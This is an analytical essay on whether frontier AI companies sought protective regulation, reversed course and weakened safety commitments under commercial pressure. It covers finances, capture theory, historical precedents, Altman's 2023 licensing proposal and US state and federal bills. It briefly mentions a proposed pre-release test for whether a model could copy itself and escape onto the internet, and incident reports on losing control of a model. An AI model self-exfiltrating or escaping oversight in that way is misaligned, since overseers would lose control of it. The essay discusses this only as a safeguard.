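# Commercial pressure, AI companies' safety commitments and regulatory capture

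## The companies, their safety promises and the claim being tested

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems began as small research groups that publicly promised to be careful. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are now among the most valuable businesses in the world. Critics say the companies first asked governments for regulation that would have kept rivals out, then opposed regulation once they led the market. They also say the companies let their safety promises weaken over the same period as they needed more revenue.

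A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Training such a model takes enormous amounts of computing power, so frontier developers are few and need a great deal of money.

A *safety commitment* is a company's public promise to follow a safety practice, whether or not anyone can enforce it. In July 2023, for example, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that internal and external experts would test new models before release. The promise was voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

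A *safety framework* is a company's published policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, requires stricter safeguards as models become more capable. Each company writes its own framework and can usually change it without anyone's permission.

*Commercial pressure* is the influence of revenue goals, investors, capital needs and competition for customers on a company's decisions. A manager who shortens a round of testing because a rival is about to release a model is responding to commercial pressure, even if nobody ordered the change.

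### From research groups to market leaders

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They wanted AI to benefit all of humanity, and they argued that a laboratory with no duty to earn a return could pursue that aim more freely. Because computing power was expensive, OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, with a cap on what investors could earn, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which made OpenAI the best-known AI company in the world within weeks.

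Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers, including his sister Daniela, eventually followed, according to Contrary Research. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some say Altman and Dario Amodei also clashed personally. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

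For its first few years Anthropic was a small business. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion that December. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, takes quarterly figures from the prospectus of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. The company's valuation rose even faster, from $183 billion when Fortune profiled it to $965 billion six months later, in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

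Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* describes the initial public offering as the largest in history, exceeding the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. The shares sold at $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50. They fell more than 10% the next day, when Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, put the total raised at $119.5 billion. The offer price implied a value of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had first expected, according to a Financial Times report cited by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*.

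OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026 and now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1. In September it sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, so it lowered the target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It reportedly received $11 billion of that in early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

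| Date | Company | Money raised | Revenue | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Anthropic | – | $9 billion run rate | $183 billion | Futurum Group; Fortune |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | – | $852 billion | Deutscher; Futurum Group |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $11.6 billion (April to June) | $965 billion | Futurum Group; Sacra |
| November 6, 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion, with up to $9 billion to follow | $50 billion annualized (end of September) | $1.25 trillion | Deutscher |
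| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic | $81.3 billion | $17 billion (July to September) | $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $1.76 trillion at the close | CBS News; Sacra; Faisal; Nolan |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's $50 billion. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure is net and the companies may count sales through partners differently.

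Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has nearly a trillion dollars of computing commitments to pay for, according to The Register's reading of the prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centers exceeded $665 billion by July, according to a report in The Information that Deutscher cites. These commitments are better evidence of commercial pressure than the headline losses. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment resulting from the company's rising valuation. Its operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic was therefore close to covering its running costs, but it would need years of further growth to pay for the contracts it had signed.

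### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Not every frontier developer is a careful startup that became a giant. DeepMind began as an independent company in London in 2010, but Google bought it in 2014, years before the present generation of AI models, and merged it with its own AI research group in 2023. Meta was already a large and profitable social media company when it built its AI laboratory.

Google and Meta differ from OpenAI in two ways. They pay for AI largely out of advertising revenue, so they do not depend on the next funding round as OpenAI does, although they compete for the same customers and answer to shareholders. They had also lobbied for years on privacy, competition and online content before anyone proposed a law on frontier AI, so it would be hard to identify a moment when they became dominant and changed their minds about regulation. Their safety commitments can be examined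 in the same way as other companies', which makes the two companies useful for comparison. If Google's commitments weakened as much as OpenAI's, the need for outside capital cannot be the whole cause.

xAI is a startup, but Musk founded it in 2023, after ChatGPT had already created the market. It has no long early period as a research group to measure its later conduct against.

### Six claims in one

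The critics come from camps that agree on little else. Some favor light regulation and think the companies exaggerate the danger. David Sacks, as President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of stirring up fear to obtain rules that suited it. Others think the danger is real and the companies are adding to it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety concerns.

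An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision. It wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too.

The popular version of the criticism combines both camps' complaints into a single story with six parts. A reader can accept some parts and reject others, and each part needs its own kind of evidence.

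1. **The companies asked for regulation.** Testimony, letters about particular bills and published policy proposals can settle this. A request for a specific legal duty, such as a license or a compulsory test, is strong evidence. General praise for "thoughtful regulation" is weak, and a company that offered such praise but never backed a bill would count against the claim.

2. **The rules they asked for would have protected them.** This needs a mechanism. A rule protects established companies if it shuts newcomers out or costs them more in proportion to their size, as a license with a high fixed cost would. An exemption for small developers points the other way. Motive is a separate matter, since a rule can shield a market leader and still be good policy.

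3. **They turned against regulation once they were dominant.** The evidence has to show one company taking opposite positions on comparable rules, with its rise to dominance in between. Objections to a badly drafted bill, or to a patchwork of differing state laws, prove less. A market leader that goes on supporting binding rules is a counterexample.

4. **Their safety commitments weakened.** Here the method is to compare successive versions of the same document. A commitment weakens when a change narrows it, makes it less binding, removes it or moves it to a non-binding document. New or stricter promises belong in the count as well, because a list of deletions alone would make any policy under revision look worse than it is.

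5. **Commercial pressure caused the weakening.** Internal documents or sworn testimony would be the best evidence. Failing those, one can look at whether changes cluster around product launches and funding rounds, and whether the companies under the most pressure weakened their commitments the most. The claim suffers if companies under little pressure made the same changes, or if something else fits the dates as well, such as new technical findings or a change of government.

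6. **The companies captured their regulators.** Regulatory capture is a state in which an industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards itself. Spending on lobbying shows an attempt. Proof of capture also requires a result: a rule, or the absence of one, that serves the industry at the public's expense and that would probably have been different without the industry's efforts. Laws that pass over the companies' objections count against it.

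The claim about cause is likely to be the hardest to test. In June, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that within a fortnight both companies had published warnings that AI was advancing too fast for regulators, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public. The timing is awkward for them, but it does not show that commercial pressure altered any safety decision. A company that sincerely believed AI to be dangerous, and believed itself more careful than its rivals, might do the same.

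The other episode concerns OpenAI's stock market plans. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, giving the work still to do on safety and alignment as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI may have been putting safety ahead of money, but it also had an ordinary commercial reason to wait, since the first half of its year had been slow, according to its president, Greg Brockman. Both explanations may be true, and an outsider who knows only the decision and its date cannot tell how much each mattered.

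### A problem with the order of events

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. OpenAI already led the market. The start of its history therefore does not fit the critics' account, in which a company asks for regulation before it leads the market and resists it afterward.

Critics can reasonably answer that a leading company has the most to gain from rules that keep others out, which strengthens the charge of self-protection. But this also makes the supposed reversal harder to explain. If OpenAI was dominant both when it asked for licensing and when it later objected to regulation, dominance cannot have caused the change. The cause would have to be something that changed after 2023, such as the content of the bills, the government in Washington, the strength of rivals or the size of OpenAI's own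 financial commitments.

Anthropic is a better test because it was a small business in 2023 and had overtaken OpenAI in revenue by the autumn of 2026. If dominance turns companies against regulation, Anthropic should have become more opposed to it over those three years.

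## How regulation can protect an incumbent, and whether the 2023 calls for licensing did

Companies usually complain about regulation, so a company that asks for it arouses suspicion. When Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, critics said OpenAI wanted a rule that smaller rivals could not afford. Whether they were right depends partly on economics, because a rule that costs a company money can leave it better off only under certain conditions.

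### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. An industry can seek four things from government: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices.

A limit on entry is often worth more to established companies than a cash subsidy, because it keeps profits with them, while a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its power over insurance for new banks to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent.

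Rules against substitutes can be less obvious. In the early 1930s railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks and turned to state regulation for help. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

Stigler also found limits to what a dominant company can get from regulation. Small companies have more influence in politics than in the market, so the rules tend to treat them favorably. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8 percent. A market leader that asks for regulation may therefore get a rule that favors its smaller rivals.

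Later writers have treated Stigler's general claim with caution. A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large established firms can afford it far more easily than small innovators.

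### How a cost can become an advantage

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explain in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain from a rule that raises everyone's costs if it raises competitors' costs more than its own. A company that cuts its prices to weaken competitors loses money while it does so, whereas raising their costs can be profitable immediately. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

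Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. If the rivals' costs rise, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols, the strategy pays if

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εs))

Here ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the increase in rivals' cost of producing one more unit. The dominant firm's market share is σ. The elasticity ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and the elasticity εs measures how strongly rivals expand their output when it does. The right-hand side is the rise in the market price if the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged.

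Suppose, as an invented example, that the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 0.5 and εs is 1. The divisor is then 2, so a rule that adds $10 to rivals' cost per unit raises the price by $5. The dominant firm profits if the rule adds less than $5 to its own average cost. The gain shrinks if customers respond more strongly to price.

Consumers usually lose, because they pay more. But Salop and Scheffman say that if the strategy also increases demand, consumers can be better off even at a higher price. A safety standard might increase demand by making a product more trustworthy.

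Unlike the cost in the $10 example, a license's flat annual cost does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives existing rivals no reason to raise their prices. It protects the leader only if it drives some rivals out of the market or discourages others from entering.

Suppose complying with an AI law costs every company $20 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, the smaller company would avoid this cost. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the cost of any real law.

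| Annual revenue | Compliance cost, no exemption | Compliance cost, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.2% of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |
| $500 million | 4% of revenue | 4% of revenue |
| $50 million | 40% of revenue | nothing |

The exemption removes the barrier for the entrant and leaves the leader with a small cost that the entrant avoids. The burden is now heaviest for a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue. It pays 4% of its revenue, 20 times the leader's share, but a 4% cost is far less likely to ruin it than a 40% cost. The design of the exemption therefore matters more than the size of the fee.

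### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule that protects a few companies still needs political support, and Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described where that support can come from. Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission and had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the White House. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would get rid of them.

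Yandle compared this with laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut down competitors for a day. He thought such alliances succeeded most often on issues that already seriously concerned the public, such as alcohol.

The theory explains why a rule wins support, not whether the rule is good. Bootleggers may profit from a Sunday closing law whether or not it reduces drunkenness. The same person can also belong to both groups. An executive, for example, can believe that a technology is dangerous and also expect to profit from the rules that govern it.

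### Cigarettes and social media

The 2009 US tobacco law fits Yandle's description closely. Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, supported giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco, as did the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the American Cancer Society. Philip Morris's main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, which opponents nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

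The law could protect a market leader in two ways. It restricted advertising, which new brands need more than famous ones do. It also required FDA authorization for new products, unless they were substantially equivalent to products already on sale in February 2007. But the fees that funded the regulation rose with market share, so they did not fall hardest on small companies.

Control over entry to the market did become important, although not quite as the nickname suggested. After the FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes in 2016, small producers struggled with its application process, and the agency rejected a very large number of products. The first e-cigarette it authorized, in October 2021, belonged to R.J. Reynolds, which had gone to court in 2009 to block parts of the law. That an established company benefited from a law it had fought suggests that a company's position on a bill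 is a poor guide to who will eventually gain from it.

Tobacco is also unusual in that lawsuits forced the industry to release millions of internal documents. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone used them for a 2005 article in the journal *Tobacco Control* on why Philip Morris wanted regulation. They found that the company hoped to repair its public image and improve its position in lawsuits. Both motives are self-interested, but they differ from a plan to shut out competitors.

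Facebook's case is weaker. In March 2019, a year after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. He wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Facebook already had to comply with the GDPR, so similar laws elsewhere would have cost it relatively little. In 2021 he proposed that platforms keep their protection from liability for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful material. Facebook employed tens of thousands of people on safety and security, which a small forum could not have matched. But Zuckerberg suggested that the standard could vary with a platform's size.

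There is evidence that the GDPR, the European privacy law, favored large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. The market for these services also became 17% more concentrated, because the smaller suppliers lost the most business. The proposal on users' posts had no comparable effect, because Congress did not enact it in that session or the next. As for motive, Facebook was facing privacy investigations and calls to break it up, so it had reason to prefer moderate rules to harsher ones, whether or not they hurt its rivals.

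MediaWell noted in 2023 that Altman, like Zuckerberg, had appeared before Congress and asked for more regulation of his own industry.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft asked for in May 2023

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law on May 16, 2023 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would make, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the license. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, with independent experts auditing the results.

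Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law should cover. Altman replied that the easiest method would be a threshold based on the computing power used in training. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for less capable models so that regulation would not stop startups, individual researchers or open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use.

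Altman returned to the point when Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licenses were for models much more powerful than the existing ones. So OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, might not have needed a license under the scheme he described.

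On May 22 Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever put similar ideas in writing. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposes an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and restrict projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" would need no licenses or audits. The three gave no number for the threshold, and Quartz wrote at the time that it was unclear which models would fall below it.

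They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. This proposal has received less attention than licensing, but under Stigler's theory it would be at least as suspect. Such an agreement could also preserve the leading developers' advantage, unless it left other companies free to catch up.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, published *Governing AI* on May 25. It endorsed Altman's idea of an agency, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Calls For New Agency To Oversee And License AI*. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that Microsoft thought existing law could handle most uses of AI, but wanted licenses for highly capable general-purpose models and for the data centers that train and run them. Under such a threshold, a company would need a model license only if its model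 were powerful enough, but even a small company with such a model would need one. Microsoft was one of the world's largest data center owners, so it was better placed than most companies to meet the licensing requirements.

In September Microsoft supported a framework for AI legislation from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which included licensing by an independent body. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) said the framework struck "a sensible balance".

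### The moat argument

In the autumn of 2023, three well-known figures in technology argued that leading AI companies were trying to use regulation as a *moat*, a lasting barrier that protects a company from competitors. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, gave a talk on regulatory capture that used Stigler's theory and warned about AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry.

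Applied to licensing, the argument needs four premises:

1. The cost of complying with a license is largely fixed.
2. Rivals would bear that cost worse than the companies that asked for it.
3. Congress could realistically have passed the rule.
4. The companies asked for it in order to protect themselves.

A license application, an outside audit and a team of lawyers are fixed costs, roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly that laws written for one technology tend to entrench established companies, and prefers to rely on general law. Hawley similarly suggested at the hearing that people who suffer harm should be able to sue. Under liability, a company pays in proportion to the harm it causes rather than paying to enter the market, although it may need insurance. Altman did not offer licensing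 as a way to avoid lawsuits, which would have looked self-serving. He told Senator Lindsey Graham that people should be able to sue AI companies, and that OpenAI did not claim the legal immunity that social media companies have for their users' posts.

The best reply is that compliance would have been a small part of the cost of competing at the frontier. Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and later models cost far more. A company that could raise such sums could probably pay for an audit. If computing power already keeps most companies out, a license adds little to the barrier. This reply fails if a license takes long to obtain, because a year's delay can ruin a startup that could easily afford the fee. In May 2023, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had proposed a rule detailed enough for anyone to estimate the cost or the delay.

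The thresholds are the obvious defense against the claim that licensing would burden rivals. Altman asked for the strictest rules to apply to his own company and for startups to be spared, the opposite of what a simple version of the theory predicts. As the compliance example shows, an exemption can remove the barrier completely for a small entrant.

But OpenAI proposed thresholds based on capability or computing power, not revenue. An exemption based on capability protects a newcomer only until it becomes a serious competitor to the leaders. Anthropic was still a small business in 2023, so an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million would have covered it. A capability threshold might not have, because Anthropic was already building some of the most capable models.

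Once a developer publishes an open model, people can copy it and keep running it, so an agency cannot recall it by withdrawing the license. A strict licensing rule might therefore have prevented Meta from publishing its most powerful models, even though Meta could afford any plausible fee. In Stigler's terms, such a rule suppresses a substitute, as butter producers try to do with margarine. The threat to open models is the most convincing part of the moat argument, because an exemption for small companies does not address it. Stability AI, a startup that published its models, evidently saw the danger. Before Altman testified, it sent the Senate a paper defending open models as good for competition and transparency, which is linked in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*.

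A regulator could still have a good reason to treat open models strictly. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it is more dangerous when nobody can recall it. The rule would then protect both the public and OpenAI.

In 2023, licensing seemed to have some chance of becoming law. The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Industry also had a strong voice in the discussion. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that the 21 people who testified at the subcommittee's six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

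Licensing did not protect OpenAI from competitors, whatever the company intended, because Congress never created the agency or the license. The closest measure was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on very large training runs but not to get permission for them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The request may have been meant to protect the company even though it failed. A company may even gain from a request that it expects to fail, since it appears responsible without being bound by the rule. Two other witnesses at the hearing described related risks. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of OpenAI, warned of rules that look like action but only "keep out the little players". Christina Montgomery of IBM worried that a debate about agencies could distract from holding companies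 accountable for the harm they were already causing. Her objection would have applied to a license that covered only future models.

People with no stake in OpenAI's profits wanted rules similar to those Altman proposed. Marcus told the Senate that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before wide release, and an agency able to recall products afterward. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers wrote that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable models. Their support shows that a person could favor licensing for safety alone, but not that Altman did, since people who would profit from a law can support it alongside people who favor it on principle.

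Altman's history counts somewhat in his favor. He called for government regulation of superhuman AI in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed. He also testified that he had no equity in the company, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a chief executive gains power and reputation from a company's success even without shares. Marcus, who had little reason to flatter him, said Altman's sincerity about the risks was obvious in person.

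### Effect and motive

There is better evidence about the proposals' effects than about the motives behind them. A universal license with a high fixed cost would have favored OpenAI and Microsoft over small companies, but the proposals they made exempted less capable models, so most small companies would have been little affected. The likely losers were companies approaching the frontier and large developers of open models. Nobody wrote the law in full, and a different threshold could change these conclusions. No license came into force, so the licensing proposals had no actual effect on market entry.

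Motive is harder to establish because almost everyone in the debate took a position that suited their interests. If self-interest is enough to discredit the calls for licensing, it also discredits the critics. OpenAI and Microsoft had a leading model and favored licenses for leading models. IBM, which sold AI mainly to other businesses, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses. Meta published its models, and LeCun attacked rules that might have stopped it from doing so. Gurley and Ng, who were also critics, both invested in startups.

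The exemptions are also inconclusive. OpenAI offered them without waiting for its opponents to demand them, which suggests that it was not trying to exclude every small rival. But Stigler's work on oil quotas suggests that small companies have political influence, so a leading company may have to exempt them to get a rule passed. Internal documents from 2023 could help show which explanation is right, as Philip Morris's internal documents did in its case.

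Altman's later conduct is a less direct test. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* that by May 2025 he was warning the Senate against rules that would slow American companies down. This is hard to reconcile with a steady plan to use licensing to protect OpenAI from competitors, unless the company had concluded that it no longer needed that protection, and equally hard to reconcile with an unchanged belief that powerful models need a licensing agency.

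## Whether the companies changed their positions on regulation

People usually cite Altman's Senate appearances in May 2023 and May 2025 as evidence that AI companies ask for regulation and later oppose it. The appearances show a reversal in the strict sense only if OpenAI became dominant between them and the two rules were comparable.

Rules are comparable if they place similar duties on companies for similar models. For example, a license requirement for powerful models is comparable to a law requiring government approval before release, but not to a law requiring labels on AI-generated pictures.

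Other conduct can look like a reversal. A company may praise regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. That is arguably worse, but it does not show that dominance changed the company's position. A company may also object to the details of one bill, in which case it should support the bill if legislators fix them. Or it may want Congress to write the rules instead of the states. If it is sincere, it should support a federal proposal with similar duties when one appears.

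### OpenAI in Brussels and Sacramento

In June 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. In a paper it gave to officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The Act places much heavier duties on high-risk systems. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

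The lobbying came before the public call for licensing, so it was not a reversal. OpenAI wrote the paper in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing. The charge that the company said different things in public and in private is more accurate, but not entirely. Altman told senators that he wanted licenses for models much more powerful than the existing ones, and GPT-3 dated from 2020, so a person could consistently hold both views.

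California's SB 1047 was much closer to what Altman had requested. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether the models could cause a catastrophe, be able to shut them down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The bill was milder than Altman's proposal because it did not require a license.

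OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener. On August 21, 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle AI risks to national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized any particular provision, and that a company could not escape the bill by moving because it applied to anyone doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

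If Wiener was right, OpenAI objected to his bill because it preferred federal law, not because of the bill's details. OpenAI had by then endorsed a federal bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, but that act would not have required OpenAI to test anything. It would mainly have given a legal basis to the government's AI Safety Institute, which worked on voluntary standards.

### The turn against approval

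In March 2025, OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy. It proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, and asked for *preemption*, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested the AI Safety Institute as the main point of contact. It also noted that Congress had passed no law governing the industry, while many states were considering their own.

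In the submission, OpenAI asked the federal government to remove state duties without replacing them with binding federal ones. This undermines the defense that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 only because it preferred federal law.

In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be for the United States, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". His positions in 2023 and 2025 are close to opposites, because a license for powerful models is a form of prior approval and he now asked for a single, light federal framework. The question was leading, though, and someone could support a narrow license while opposing a heavy-handed one. The change still does not meet the strict definition, because OpenAI already led the market in 2023.

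In his 2025 testimony, Altman's reason was competition, above all with China. That is consistent with the events of that January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled OpenAI's and President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on AI. But neither event can explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047 five months earlier. The most obvious change between May 2023 and August 2024 is that a legislature was about to pass a bill. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, criticized Altman at the time for calling for regulation and then opposing it once it was under consideration.

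OpenAI was still resisting state rules in August 2025, when California was considering SB 53, a bill requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked California to align its rules with federal and international ones. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, lists no public stance by OpenAI on SB 53. OpenAI welcomed the law after Newsom signed it that September. Lehane later counted it among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", although OpenAI supported it only after it passed.

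### OpenAI's return to binding rules in 2026

OpenAI's first notable move in the states in 2026 was to support an Illinois bill, SB 3444, in April (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). The bill would have limited when people could sue over harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, provided that the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. In 2023, Altman told the Senate that people should be able to sue AI companies. He did not promise to accept liability in every case, so OpenAI's position changed only partially, but the change favored the company.

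By early June OpenAI had also endorsed SB 315, an Illinois safety bill that combined duties like those in California's law with a requirement for independent audits. On June 2 it published a blueprint for a federal law that would codify the safety measures from California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states would pass matching laws and Congress would turn them into a national standard. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint came a day after a White House order on AI security and in the same week as Altman's meetings with congressional leaders. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law at about the same time.

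In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called that draft "a productive step forward" but warned states against "mission creep" and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. By September 9, OpenAI was willing to go further. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress for mandatory safety rules before it adjourned and endorsed four more California bills. SB 813 and AB 1405 concerned independent safety assessments and the people who carry them out. The other two concerned children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes.

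On September 15 Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported the independent assessments in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had developed from their draft. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind, although OpenAI had included independent audits in its own proposals in July. OpenAI supported parts of the bill but did not endorse all of it.

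### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and gives larger companies more duties:

- Any developer of such a model would publish a report when it releases a new one. It would also report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
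- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and follow it. An outside auditor would check each year that it had done so.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire a verification organization with a license from the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, and report to the department at least every six months.

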